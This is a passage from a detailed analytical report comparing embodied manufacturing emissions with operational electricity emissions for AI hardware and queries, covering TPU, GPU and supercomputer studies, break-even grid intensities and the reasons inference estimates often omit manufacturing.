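The calculation therefore seems to treat Meta's spending on consultants and food as part of its data centres. The share would be 59% without purchased goods and services. That figure may leave out some data centre equipment, but it still includes capital goods unrelated to data centres.

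Meta's company-wide figure of 59% is still well above the 30% for the six AI models, even though both use location-based accounting for electricity emissions. One likely reason is that the company figure counts new hardware in full in the year of purchase, and Meta was expanding quickly in 2022.

The 2024 paper uses the word "dominating" again, this time about computing in general. Its main example is the iPhone. Manufacturing rose from 49% of an early model's lifetime emissions to 83% of the iPhone 15 Pro's. A phone uses little electricity and spends much of its time idle, so this trend is poor evidence about AI servers that run day and night.

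### Which citations are sound?

*Sustainable AI* is a reasonable source for the claim that embodied emissions were roughly 30% of the total for six Facebook models, with location-based accounting for electricity. A citation should mention that this is an estimate based on a desktop computer. The paper also supports the claim that embodied emissions can exceed operational emissions when a company takes credit for clean power.

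Wu et al.'s paper doesn't support a claim that embodied emissions are 30% of a chatbot query's footprint, because none of the six models was a chatbot and the split between operational and embodied emissions includes training. Scope 3 emissions are more than half of Facebook's total, but that doesn't show that embodied emissions are more than half of AI's.

Wu and colleagues count both the 70% operational share and the 30% embodied share, and they estimate that the full footprint of the six models is 1.4 to 1.5 times the operational emissions alone. In the 2021 version, they call for all published research papers to disclose both kinds of emissions. When embodied data aren't available, they recommend describing the hardware, the number of machines and the total running time, which would let someone else estimate the embodied emissions later.

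## How large is the embodied share in newer measurements?

Recent studies put the embodied share of AI emissions between 4% and 46%, mostly because they assume very different electricity supplies. With location-based accounting, manufacturing accounts for about a tenth of the hardware's lifetime emissions on Google's average grid mix and almost half on France's low-carbon grid. Counting Google's purchases of clean power raises its embodied share to about a quarter.

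The newest chip figures are for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU. Huang and Patterson (2026) assessed it in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, using power data from January 2026 and the life cycle method that Schneider and colleagues had applied to five earlier TPUs.

Two studies cover training on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) examines a model that a French consortium trained on Nvidia H100s. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) examines a model trained in 2022 on the older A100s.

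The French company Mistral AI published an assessment of both training and inference in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025).

In the table, the first of two values is location-based and the second market-based.

| Study | Hardware | Lifetime | What counts as embodied | Grid factor (g/kWh) | Embodied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues (all uses) | Five TPUs | 6 years | TPUs, host, transport, building | 366 / 135 | 9–11% / 20–26% |
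| Huang and Patterson (all uses) | Ironwood TPU | 6 years (same method) | TPUs, host, transport, building | 345 / 94 | 8% / 23% |
| Elsworth and colleagues (inference) | Servers for Gemini prompts | 6 years | Scope 3 emissions of accelerators and host, plus some Scope 1 | 345 / 94 | Up to 11% / 30% |
| Mistral AI (training and inference) | Servers for Mistral Large 2 | Not given | Servers, transport, disposal, building | Location-based, value not given | About 11% |
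| Léobet and colleagues (training) | H100 supercomputer | 10 years for computing, 9–25 for the rest | Computing, storage, power and cooling equipment | 21.7 | 46% |
| Morrison and colleagues (training and development) | H100 and MI250X | 4 years | Servers and GPUs | 332 | 4% |
| Luccioni and colleagues (training) | A100 | 6 years, in use 85% of the time | Servers and GPUs | 57 | 22% |

Only the Gemini study covers inference alone.

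The 46% embodied share for Lucie is slightly too high. Léobet and colleagues count 18 tonnes a year of emissions from leaked refrigerant and backup diesel as manufacturing, although these are normally counted as operational. Reclassifying them as operational lowers the embodied share to 42%. The team also multiplied electricity use measured in 2025 by France's 2024 grid factor. With both the reclassification and the 2025 factor of 19.6 g/kWh, the embodied share would be about 44%.

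### Does Mistral's 1.14 g per response include manufacturing?

Mistral AI reports that a 400-token response from its assistant, Le Chat, causes 1.14 g of CO2e. The company says this figure covers "impacts from manufacturing servers" as well as energy use, but it leaves out the user's phone or laptop.

Mistral hasn't published the embodied share of those 1.14 g, but it did publish a chart of emissions over the model's whole life cycle. The software developer Simon Willison describes the chart in a post also titled *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (Willison, 2025). According to his description, running the servers and support equipment for training and inference causes 85.5% of emissions. Making, transporting and disposing of the servers causes 11%, and building the data centre causes less than 1%. Users' equipment accounts for another 3%, and leaving it out barely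 changes the other shares.

If a response had the same split as the whole life cycle, about 0.13 g of the 1.14 g would come from making servers. The true figure could be higher or lower, because training and inference may use different servers, run on different grids and keep the hardware busy to different degrees. Willison found it frustrating that the chart combines training and inference.

The 11% is close to the location-based shares for Google's TPUs, but it relies on rougher data. Mistral AI says it had to approximate the embodied emissions of GPUs because no reliable inventory existed yet. Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out the assessment, makes the same complaint in *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) and asks companies such as Nvidia to release more data.

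### The break-even grid intensity

An embodied share applies only to the grid for which the analyst calculated it. A more useful number for comparing studies is the break-even grid intensity, at which the electricity a machine uses over its lifetime causes as many emissions as making it did:

Break-even grid intensity = embodied total ÷ lifetime electricity

For the TPU v6e, Schneider and colleagues' location-based figures imply about 15,700 kWh of lifetime electricity (5,759 kg ÷ 0.366 kg/kWh). Dividing its 692 kg of embodied emissions by that electricity gives a break-even intensity of 44 g/kWh, at which the embodied share would be exactly half. This is the same number used earlier to calculate the Gemini prompt's share of manufacturing emissions. The cleaner the grid, the larger the embodied share would be.

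| Hardware or workload | Embodied emissions | Electricity | Break-even (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | 402 kg | 8,500 kWh | 47 |
| TPU v4i | 386 kg | 8,600 kWh | 45 |
| TPU v6e | 692 kg | 15,700 kWh | 44 |
| Gemini prompt (inference) | Up to 0.010 g | 0.24 Wh | Up to 42 |
| TPU v4 | 693 kg | 16,900 kWh | 41 |
| TPU v5p | 1,101 kg | 31,500 kWh | 35 |
| Ironwood | Not given | Not given | 28–30 |
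| Lucie's supercomputer (training), per year | 176 tonnes | 10,299 MWh | 17 |
| BLOOM (training) | 11.2 tonnes | 690 MWh | 16 |
| Olmo 3 (training and development) | 172 tonnes | 12,300 MWh | 14 |

Ironwood's break-even is calculated from its two published embodied shares. A share of 23% at 94 g/kWh implies a break-even of 28 g/kWh, and a share of 8% at 345 g/kWh implies 30 g/kWh. Rounding could explain the difference. For Lucie, the published 46/54 split would give about 18 g/kWh, but counting refrigerant and diesel as operational lowers it to 17.

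The break-even intensity also gives the embodied share on any other grid:

Embodied share = break-even ÷ (break-even + grid intensity)

Schneider and colleagues provide a way to check this. They estimate that a v6e's operational emissions would be about 40% of its total if clean sources supplied 90% of its electricity, hour by hour. At the corresponding 31 g/kWh, the formula gives an embodied share of 44 ÷ 75, or 59%, which leaves 41% for operations.

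Cleaner factories would lower the break-even intensity. In the same scenario, the Google team estimates that running factories on 90% clean power would cut manufacturing emissions by 47%. Operational and embodied emissions would then be roughly equal again.

### Correcting an operational-only estimate

Because the break-even intensity is the hardware's embodied emissions per kilowatt-hour, an analyst who knows only a query's electricity use can add it (44 g/kWh for the TPU v6e) to the grid factor:

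Corrected emissions = electricity × (grid intensity + break-even intensity)

A query that uses 0.3 Wh on a grid emitting 345 g/kWh has operational emissions of 0.104 g. Adding 44 g/kWh to the grid factor to account for embodied emissions adds 0.013 g, which raises the estimate by 13% to 0.117 g. At the French factor of 21.7 g/kWh, the same 0.013 g triples the estimate, from 0.0065 g to 0.020 g.

The correction works with either a location-based or a market-based factor, but the electricity figure has to cover everything the TPU's lifetime electricity covers: the accelerators, the host, idle time and cooling. Applying 44 g/kWh to the energy of busy accelerators alone leaves out some of the manufacturing emissions. For the median Gemini prompt, the active accelerators use 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh, so the correction would be about 40% too small.

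The hardware also has to be similar in lifetime, power use and workload. For a busy inference service on recent accelerators, Google's results suggest adding roughly 30–50 g/kWh. The 14–17 g/kWh from the training studies would probably be too low, because training usually uses chips more heavily than inference does. Two of the three studies also count only servers and GPUs.

### How much of the disagreement comes from electricity?

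The studies of Lucie, BLOOM and Olmo 3 give embodied shares of 42% (after the correction), 22% and 4%. If all three had used France's 2024 electricity emission factor of 21.7 g/kWh, the shares would have been 42%, 43% and 39%. The carbon intensity of the electricity therefore explains almost all of the difference between the shares.

The close match is partly luck. Léobet and colleagues include storage, power and cooling equipment, which the other two studies leave out, and this raises the embodied share. But they also spread the computing hardware's embodied emissions over ten years instead of four or six, which lowers it.

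The choice of grid factor can change the embodied share even for the same supercomputer. Luccioni and colleagues used 57 g/kWh for Jean Zay, from a 2020 source, while the Lucie study used 21.7 g/kWh, from France's grid operator. Using the lower factor would nearly double BLOOM's embodied share.

A high embodied share can also go with low total emissions. If Lucie's supercomputer ran on the Texas electricity that Morrison and colleagues used (332 g/kWh), its embodied share would fall from 42% to about 5%, but its total emissions would be almost nine times as high.

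At 21.7 g/kWh, the five TPUs would have embodied shares of 62–69%, well above the roughly 40% in the three training studies. The remaining gap must come from differences in lifetime, utilisation, boundary and the hardware itself. The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time for the TPU v6e.

| Assumption for the TPU v6e | Embodied share |
|---|---|
| As published, location-based (366 g/kWh) | 11% |
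| Clean power matched by hour and place (212 g/kWh) | 17% |
| Market-based (135 g/kWh) | 24% |
| French grid (21.7 g/kWh) | 67% |
| 3-year lifetime, location-based | 18% |
| 10-year lifetime, location-based | 7% |
| Idle for its whole life, location-based | 17% |
| Only the TPU tray counts as embodied, location-based | 5% |

Changing only the accounting method more than doubles the embodied share, from 11% to 24%. The 212 g/kWh factor is Schneider and colleagues' estimate for Google in 2023 under hourly matching. Hourly matching removes some of the credit for clean power, which would raise the operational emissions counted and lower the embodied share.

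#### Lifetime

A longer lifetime lowers the embodied share because manufacturing emissions stay fixed while emissions from electricity use accumulate over more years. Extending the v6e's life from three years to ten lowers its break-even intensity from about 81 to 29 g/kWh.

The Lucie study spreads manufacturing emissions over ten years because Jean Zay's operator uses its machines for intensive computing for five or six years and then for lighter work for several more. But the study compares a tenth of the manufacturing emissions with a year of electricity from the intensive period. The machines will probably use less electricity later, so their lifetime embodied share on the same grid would be higher. If the computing hardware lasted only six years, the break-even intensity would rise from 17 to 22 g/kWh, which is still half the v6e's.

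Much of the remaining gap comes from how much electricity the chips use. Each H100 at Jean Zay, including its share of storage and cooling, uses about 7,100 kWh a year, 2.7 times as much as a v6e. The embodied estimates, which include each chip's share of the server, are much closer, at 514 kg for the H100 and 583 kg for the v6e.

#### Utilisation

A busier machine has a lower embodied share because extra work increases its electricity use but not its manufacturing emissions. Schneider and colleagues ran two training tasks on v5e machines. The embodied share was about 23% for the task that drew an average of 1,386 watts per machine and about 20% for the one that drew 1,728 watts.

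The effect is limited for TPUs because idle machines still draw about 60% of their average power. Even a v6e that sat idle for six years would have an embodied share of only 17% on Google's average grid. However, all of its emissions would be wasted because it would do no useful work.

The effect can be much larger on GPUs that handle one request at a time. Luccioni and colleagues also ran BLOOM as a service for about 18 days on 16 A100s in Google's cloud, where it processed 558 requests an hour without batching. The whole system drew only 78–171 watts per GPU, although each GPU is rated at 400 watts.

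The team didn't estimate embodied emissions for this service. Applying the rate from their training estimate, about 10 g per GPU-hour, gives roughly 70 kg for the 18 days. The service used 914 kWh, so its embodied and operational emissions would be equal on a grid emitting around 75 g/kWh, compared with 16 g/kWh for training. Part of the gap is because the 914 kWh excludes cooling, but most of it comes from the light load. A modern service that batches its requests would probably be closer to Google's figures, but the example shows why an embodied share from training can be far too low for inference on similar hardware.

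#### Boundary

Counting only the TPU tray would lower the v6e's embodied share from 11% to 5%. Similarly, counting only the computing hardware in Lucie's supercomputer would lower the embodied share from 42% to 24%. That hardware accounts for 75 of the 176 tonnes of embodied emissions per year, storage for another 60, and power and cooling equipment for the rest. The study leaves out the building, which is more than 50 years old.

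Estimates for the GPU itself also differ widely. The Lucie study uses Nvidia's figure of 164 kg for an H100. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of second-hand GPUs, puts an H100 at about 34 kg because it counts only the processor chip and its memory. *Life Cycle Assessments of GPUs for Artificial Intelligence*, from the French environment agency ADEME, gives 60–150 kg for the cards it examined.

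This disagreement has little effect on Lucie's result. Lowering the GPU estimate from 164 kg to 34 kg would reduce the embodied share only from 42% to 39%, because GPUs account for about 24 of the 176 tonnes of embodied emissions per year. The choice of what to count besides the GPUs can therefore affect the result more than a fivefold difference in the GPU estimate.

The estimate for the rest of the server matters more. EcoLogits uses 7,884 kg for a server with eight GPUs, or about 985 kg per GPU, nearly twice the 514 kg in the Lucie study. The higher figure would raise the break-even intensity from 17 to 24 g/kWh.

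### Why Ironwood's share barely moves

Huang and Patterson report that Ironwood's total emissions per computation are 3.7 times lower than those of the TPU v5p, the previous chip in its class. The published figures imply that embodied emissions fell by about as much, from roughly 60 g to 16 g per 10¹⁸ operations. The embodied share of the market-based total therefore barely changed, from about 24% for the v5p to 23% for Ironwood.

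The embodied share hardly changed because it doesn't depend on how many operations a chip performs. Embodied and operational emissions per computation are each calculated by dividing total emissions of that type by the number of operations the chip performs in its lifetime. In Google's data centres, an Ironwood chip performs about five times as many operations as a v5p. If both chips had the same embodied and operational totals, both per-computation figures would have fallen to about a fifth and the share would have stayed the same.

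Ironwood's embodied emissions and electricity use per chip both seem to be about a third higher than the v5p's, so the ratio between them barely changed. These increases are why emissions per computation fell by a factor of less than four instead of five.

The same thing happened between the v5e and the v6e. Embodied emissions per computation fell from 103 g to 38 g per 10¹⁸ operations, but the market-based embodied share fell only from 26% to 24%. Making a v6e causes 72% more emissions than making a v5e, and running it uses 86% more electricity. A new chip's embodied share changes noticeably only when its manufacturing emissions and its electricity use grow at different rates.

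Ironwood's break-even intensity of 28–30 g/kWh is lower than the 35 g/kWh for the v5p in the 2025 study. But the January 2026 data imply a break-even of about 30 g/kWh for the v5p as well, so the drop may reflect changes in how Google uses its chips or calculates their emissions rather than Ironwood's new design.

Huang and Patterson also report that total emissions per computation fell for older chips between October 2024 and January 2026, by 43% for the v5e and 20% for the v6e. They attribute the v5e's drop to a 72% increase in average utilisation. Both figures also reflect a change in the market-based factor, from 135 g/kWh in the earlier results to 94 g/kWh in the later ones. The lower factor alone would have cut each chip's total by about 23%, which is about half of the v5e's improvement and slightly more than all of the v6e's. The comparison between Ironwood and the v5p isn't affected,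 because both results use the 2024 factor.

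## Why do most inference estimates count only operational emissions?

Researchers have studied inference more often than the manufacturing of the hardware that performs it. *From Cradle to Cloud* reviews 61 works from 2019 to 2025, of which 36 cover inference and 20 cover hardware manufacturing. Few connect the two. Eleven of the 61 works explicitly report energy use at the inference stage, six report greenhouse gas emissions, and only two report embodied impacts.

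The review also lists 25 works that cover data centre infrastructure, but most of them treat the building as a multiplier on the computing equipment's energy, as PUE does. This leaves out the emissions from constructing the building.

*Unraveling the Hidden Environmental Impacts of AI Solutions for Environment* (2021) noted that most AI research covered a small part of the direct environmental impacts and neglected the production and end of life of hardware. Manufacturing received more attention in 2025, but most studies still count only electricity use.

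### Many estimates are of energy, not emissions

Several of the best-known inference figures measure energy in watt-hours, so they don't cover emissions of any kind. These include OpenAI's 0.34 Wh and Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh for ChatGPT, and Microsoft Research's median of 0.31 Wh per prompt. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, compare their own model with the Microsoft figure. They also discuss AI Energy Score and the ML.ENERGY Benchmark, two public projects that compare the energy different models use on standard tasks.

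Other estimates convert energy use to emissions but count only those from electricity. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) did this for 30 commercial and open models in *How Hungry is AI?*, and Garland and Heneghan did it for AI use at Australian universities.

| Estimate | What it reports | Does it include hardware manufacturing? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Epoch AI, Microsoft Research | Energy per query | No |
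| AI Energy Score, ML.ENERGY | Energy on standard tasks | No |
| Jegham and colleagues | Energy, water and emissions per query | No |
| Garland and Heneghan | A university's yearly energy and emissions | No |
| Google's Gemini study | Energy, water and emissions per prompt | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Emissions and other impacts per response | Yes |
| EcoLogits | Energy, emissions and other impacts per request | Yes |

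Garland and Heneghan mainly wanted to know how much electricity a university's use of AI requires, and manufacturing doesn't belong in that total. But if someone multiplies an electricity figure like this by a grid carbon intensity and calls the result a carbon footprint, the footprint omits manufacturing emissions. Many operational-only footprints probably start this way, without anyone deciding that manufacturing is unimportant.

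Regulation also favours energy figures. Garland and Heneghan point out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. Even *From Cradle to Cloud*, which calls manufacturing a "critical blind spot", suggests standard metrics that start with energy and carbon per training run and per inference, then add water. It recommends covering manufacturing as a separate life cycle stage, but doesn't propose a standard figure for manufacturing's share of a query's emissions.

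### Electricity is easier to measure

Researchers can measure a model's electricity use while it runs. Free software such as CodeCarbon and Carbontracker records the energy and estimates the emissions. Instruments in a data centre can't measure the emissions from manufacturing its chips, because those occurred at a factory before the chips were installed.

According to *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir, Gohil and colleagues, 2024), operational emissions are the simplest part of a job's footprint to calculate, because an operator can measure the job's typical power in advance, and the software that assigns jobs to servers can report the emissions with little extra effort. Including embodied emissions requires an estimate for every server in the data centre, and such estimates are highly uncertain.

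This is a good reason for a researcher who tests an open model on a borrowed server to report only electricity, but it is a weaker reason for estimates of commercial chatbots, because outsiders can't measure the electricity they use either.

Jegham and colleagues had to assume almost everything about the hardware. They started with public data on how fast each model responds, assigned each model to a size class, and assumed a number of GPUs for that class. They used other studies to estimate what share of full power the GPUs would draw, and assumed that each server handles eight requests at once. They inferred that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, ran on older A100 chips because it responded slowly. Their electricity figures are therefore modelled, just as an embodied figure would be.

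Google, which has both kinds of data for its own servers, included hardware manufacturing in its estimate for Gemini prompts. OpenAI must also know far more about its hardware than any outsider, so the difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why its figure covers only energy.

### Manufacturers published little

Until 2025, estimates that included the manufacture of AI chips had to use a figure for other hardware. Wu and colleagues, for example, used one for a desktop computer. In February 2025, Schneider and colleagues released a study of Google's TPUs, which they describe as the first published comprehensive life cycle assessment of an AI accelerator. The A100 teardown and Nvidia's own carbon footprint figures followed later that year.

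Jegham and colleagues published the first version of their paper in May 2025, between Google's assessment and the A100 teardown. They encouraged future researchers to include Scope 3 emissions "once transparent and standardized data become available". It was fair to imply that such data was not yet available for the Nvidia GPUs in their study, since Google's assessment covered only its own chips.

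By November 2026, the explanation had changed. Garland and Heneghan also leave out embodied emissions, but they acknowledge that other researchers have estimated the emissions from making accelerators and their supporting hardware. They say the missing information is how commercial services use the hardware. Of the reasons for counting only operational emissions, the shortage of manufacturing data is the one these new estimates have weakened most.

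The lack of hardware-specific manufacturing data may never have been as serious an obstacle to estimating embodied carbon as it seemed. The A100 teardown by Falk and colleagues changed the carbon estimate only modestly, so a researcher who used a generic database before 2025 would have been in roughly the right range, even though databases differed.

*From Cradle to Cloud* reports that assessments often depend on confidential manufacturing details or on a single company's figures. It found no systematic comparison of embodied impacts across GPU generations.

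The computer scientist Andrew Chien raised a more basic objection to embodied figures in 2023 on the blog of SIGARCH, an association of computer architecture researchers. A chip's embodied emissions depend heavily on which company makes it and where. Nvidia was considering using Intel's factories at the time, and Chien suggested that nearly identical GPUs might have embodied emissions that differed by a factor of eight. Differences in embodied emissions between two chip designs would then mostly reflect where the chips were made.

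Daniel Berger and colleagues already answered an earlier version of this objection on the SIGARCH blog. They argue that large variation doesn't make a measure useless, and that tools such as ACT can account for the factory's location and process. Operational emissions also vary widely by region and time of day, and researchers still use them. For a footprint estimate, the variation is a reason to find out where the chip was made or to give a range.

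### Providers keep the details needed to assign a share

Jegham and colleagues explain most fully why they left out embodied emissions. In the main text, they cite the "limited relevance to real-time deployment" and the risk of inflating per-query results. In an appendix, they add that assigning a fixed fraction of these emissions to each query is "methodologically fragile and likely to result in overestimation".

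An analyst who assigned the full manufacturing footprint to current queries without amortising it would produce the overestimate they describe. No standard method does that, so the risk is a reason to calculate the footprint properly, not to omit it.

They also mention that companies keep updating models and moving them to new hardware. This makes it hard to spread *training* emissions over queries, but it matters much less for the servers that answer them, because the same servers can run the next model.

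Garland and Heneghan similarly combine the two problems, excluding training, model development and hardware manufacturing together. They write that including them would require information about model development, hardware lifetimes, how customers share resources, and the total number of requests a model serves. They left these emissions out rather than use "an assumed universal per-request overhead". This is sensible for training, because nobody knows in advance how many requests a model will answer. Of this information, only the lifetime and the sharing of resources are essential for the serving hardware.

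The operational estimate already contains most of the information about how requests share a server. For GPT-4o, Jegham and colleagues assume a server with eight GPUs, which can draw 10.2 kW. With eight requests at a time, each request accounts for about 6.4% of that power, or about 730 watts including cooling. At this rate, their estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short query corresponds to about two seconds of server time.

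An analyst needs only two more numbers to calculate the query's share of manufacturing emissions, the server's embodied emissions and its lifetime. The table below uses values from other studies. Electricity accounts for 0.148 g of emissions per query at the carbon intensity Jegham and colleagues use for OpenAI's models, 353 g/kWh.

| Assumption about the server | Embodied emissions per query (g) | Addition to the operational estimate |
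|---|---|---|
| 3,700 kg over 4 years | 0.008 | 5% |
| 7,884 kg over 6 years | 0.011 | 7% |
| 7,884 kg over 3 years | 0.022 | 15% |

The highest embodied estimate is almost three times the lowest, but the total ranges only from 0.156 to 0.170 g. All three embodied estimates leave out idle time, as does the electricity estimate. An analyst could publish the range with its assumptions, which would give readers more information than the electricity estimate alone.

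Only providers can narrow the range much further, because published chip footprints don't show how busy a company's servers are or when it retires them. Some providers have started to give customers better data. According to Garland and Heneghan, Google Cloud estimates emissions for each customer's account, including use of the Gemini models, but not for each query or user. According to Microsoft's documentation, its emissions dashboard for Microsoft 365 doesn't cover Copilot, its AI assistant.

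### Errors in the electricity estimate can be larger

An analyst might reasonably skip a correction of 5–15% if the electricity estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three. When Jegham and colleagues varied the batch size in their estimates for GPT-4o, doubling it from four to eight requests reduced the energy per query by about 45%, and doubling it again to 16 reduced it by another 43%. The estimate for a batch of four is therefore more than three times the estimate for a batch of 16, and an outsider can't tell which is more accurate.

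The uncertainty for a whole organisation is greater still. Garland and Heneghan estimate that a university with 20,000 students currently uses 17.3 MWh a year for AI inference, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh. Their model of how fast servers process text was accurate to within a factor of two in 12 of the 13 tests kept aside to check it. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how many people use AI and what they ask it to do.

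These errors are a good reason not to report embodied emissions to three decimal places, but not to omit them altogether. An error in batch size can push the estimate up or down, while leaving out manufacturing always makes it too low, and better data on electricity use won't correct that.

Some errors also affect manufacturing and operational emissions similarly. If a server handles 16 requests at once instead of eight, each request's share of manufacturing emissions halves, and its energy use falls by 43%. The total changes a lot, but manufacturing remains a similar percentage of it. An analyst can therefore estimate that percentage fairly well even when the total is uncertain.

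Both teams include other corrections of about the same size. Jegham and colleagues multiply OpenAI's energy use by a PUE of 1.12, which adds 12%. Garland and Heneghan add 8% for uneven demand, 10% for the network and 10% for backup capacity, using values from Microsoft Research. They call the demand and backup allowances illustrative rather than measured. If a rough 10% for backup machines' electricity is acceptable, a rough allowance for making the machines should be too.

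Jegham and colleagues exclude Scope 1 emissions, such as those from backup generators, because they are small. Microsoft's Scope 1 emissions in 2023 were equal to 1.6% of its Scope 2 emissions. The same argument doesn't work for Scope 3, which they describe as typically the largest part of a data centre's life cycle footprint, citing a 66% share of Microsoft's emissions. That percentage covers much more than hardware, but it is still odd to exclude the source they describe as the largest.

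### Benchmarks need comparable results

Jegham and colleagues worried that including Scope 3 emissions could distort their ranking of models by environmental efficiency, because estimates of embodied emissions vary so much between manufacturers and factories.

The study could have used one embodied figure for every provider, probably with little distortion. For example, it could have added the TPU v6e's 44 g per kWh to each provider's grid carbon intensity, as a rough stand-in for Nvidia hardware.

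| Where the model runs | Grid carbon intensity (g/kWh) | With 44 g/kWh for hardware | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | 353 | 397 | 12% |
| Anthropic and Meta models on Amazon's cloud | 385 | 429 | 11% |
| DeepSeek models in China | 600 | 644 | 7% |

Adding manufacturing emissions would raise all the estimates by similar amounts, so the ratio between any two models would change by less than 5%. The differences between the models are far larger. A long prompt uses about 0.45 Wh on GPT-4.1 nano, the most efficient OpenAI model in the study, and about 39 Wh on OpenAI's o3. Almost all of the ranking would therefore stay the same.

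Leaving out embodied emissions is easiest to justify when a benchmark runs every model on the same hardware. A model that takes twice as long usually uses about twice as much electricity and is assigned twice the share of the hardware's manufacturing emissions, so ranking models by energy alone gives nearly the same order as ranking them by total emissions. Garland and Heneghan argue that energy comparisons need matching tasks and should report the answers' quality and length, the speed, the hardware and the system boundary. Including embodied emissions would also require stating an assumed hardware lifetime. If the benchmark compares different chips, however, energy figures alone can't show whether a more efficient chip caused more emissions during manufacturing.

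Chien also objected to combining the two kinds of emissions because several companies in a supply chain count the same embodied emissions, which gives them too much weight in the total. He made this point in his first SIGARCH post, citing *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* (Bashir, Irwin and Shenoy, 2023). He still thought that reducing embodied emissions was worthwhile.

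Berger and colleagues replied in their SIGARCH post that the overlap between companies doesn't affect a single company's report, because the scopes within that report don't overlap. A query's footprint also avoids double counting if the analyst counts the factory's emissions once and divides them among the machine's queries.

### The sunk-carbon argument

The reasons so far concern data or method, and better information could remove them. Bashir and colleagues make an argument that would hold even if a server's embodied emissions were known exactly. By the time a data centre assigns a job to a server, the emissions from making that server are already in the atmosphere. They are a sunk cost, so they shouldn't affect the choice of server.

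For a fixed set of servers, the data centre's total emissions are:

Total emissions = embodied emissions of all servers + operational emissions of the servers in use

The embodied term is the same whichever server does the work, so the only way to lower the total is to choose the server that can do the job with the lowest operational emissions.

The Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) score can lead to a different choice because it includes the embodied emissions of the server that runs the job and ignores those of the servers left idle. Bashir and colleagues show this with two Intel processors, one from 2019 and one from 2023. The newer one is more efficient, but making it caused far more emissions. They assume a five-year lifetime and electricity from Sweden's very clean grid, at 14 g/kWh.

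| Emissions per unit of performance per year (g) | 2019 processor | 2023 processor |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Operational | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| SCI score | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Total for the data centre if this processor does the work | 1.39 | 1.12 |

An operator who follows the SCI score would run the job on the older processor, which scores better, but this would produce 24% more total emissions than using the newer one. The data centre owns both processors, so their combined embodied emissions are 0.56 g whichever one runs the job. Using the older one brings the total to 1.39 g.

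The team then tested the idea on the inventory of a data centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with 740 servers of 15 types and an average age of 9.5 years. They used the sizes of real jobs from another cluster and placed each job once, rather than simulating a year of jobs starting and finishing. Assigning jobs by SCI score increased emissions by up to nearly 30% compared with assigning them by operational emissions alone. The difference was greatest when the data centre was partly full, since there is no choice of server when all of them are busy.

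The reasoning about fixed hardware is sound, but the size of the effect depends on the electricity supply. For the two Intel processors, the published numbers imply that the SCI scores would be equal at a grid carbon intensity of about 18 g/kWh. Above that, SCI would also favour the newer processor and the conflict would disappear. The MIT team assumed only 10 g/kWh so that embodied emissions would make up 20% of the total. Their embodied figures cover only the processors, so counting whole servers could extend the conflict to somewhat dirtier grids. They didn't test AI accelerators.

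Bashir and colleagues' argument also applies to a narrower question than most footprint estimates are meant to answer, which is where to run a job on servers that a company already owns. They recommend using SCI when a company decides whether to replace a server, because it can still avoid the emissions from manufacturing a new one. They consider SCI a bad guide to scheduling but describe it as an intuitive and comprehensive measure of a job's footprint. Their paper therefore doesn't support leaving embodied emissions out of a published estimate for a chatbot query.

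A user deciding whether to send a single query is in a similar position to the scheduler, because the query will use a little more electricity but won't change how many servers the company has bought. Most published estimates, however, divide a service's total electricity by its number of queries instead of measuring the extra electricity used by one more query. That total can include electricity used by idle machines. Google's figure of 0.24 Wh includes 0.02 Wh for idle machines, which would have used that electricity without the query. An analyst who leaves out manufacturing because one query can't change it should, to be consistent, also leave out the electricity used by idle machines.

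### Sustained demand leads to new hardware

Billions of queries together lead a company to buy more servers, even though no single query does. If demand for a service rises permanently by a million queries an hour, and each TPU v6e can handle 1,200 queries an hour, the company needs about 830 more TPUs. Making them, with their share of the hosts and buildings, causes about 577 tonnes of emissions. Spread over the extra queries served during the machines' six-year lifetime, this comes to 0.011 g per query.

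That equals the average share, found by dividing the emissions of existing TPUs among their queries. So when a service is growing and its machines are well used, the average is a reasonable estimate of the emissions that additional demand causes. It would be too high if the extra queries all came at night, and too low if they all came at the busiest hour.

Berger and colleagues made a related point in their SIGARCH post, a year before the sunk-carbon paper appeared. They argue that trying to reduce embodied emissions lowers demand for hardware whose manufacture causes high emissions, and gives suppliers a reason to clean up their factories. If customers and engineers consider only electricity, a chip manufacturer gains nothing from them by cutting its own emissions.

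Chien thought TSMC's customers could deal with emissions from its factories more quickly by paying for renewable power. In his first post, he estimated that building enough for TSMC would cost only $1.4 billion, which they could afford. He argued that this would eliminate the embodied emissions from TSMC's electricity, so researchers could concentrate on operational emissions.

Berger and colleagues replied that recent wind farms in Taiwan had cost 7.7 times as much per megawatt as Chien assumed. They estimated that TSMC uses about 20% of the electricity consumed by the five largest chip manufacturers, so cleaning up its supply would leave most of the industry's electricity unchanged. Renewable electricity also doesn't stop fluorinated gases from escaping from factories. They expected decarbonising the whole supply chain to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take decades, far longer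 than the lifetime of any AI server now in use.

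## When does leaving out embodied emissions change the conclusion?

An estimate that leaves out embodied emissions is always too low, but it can still lead to the right decision. If two options occupy the same hardware for the same time, manufacturing adds the same emissions to both, so the better option stays the same. The omission matters when one option needs more hardware than the other, or when someone wants a total instead of a comparison.

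### Choosing between two models

When a company is choosing between two language models to answer its users' questions on TPU v6e machines, ranking them by electricity use normally gives the right order for total emissions, because the slower model usually uses more electricity.

The order can change if the slower model draws less power. Suppose model A needs 1.2 hours of TPU time for a thousand answers and draws 350 watts, including its share of the host and cooling. Model B needs one hour and draws 430 watts. This difference in power is realistic, because when Schneider and colleagues ran two training tasks on v6e machines, one drew 22% more power than the other.

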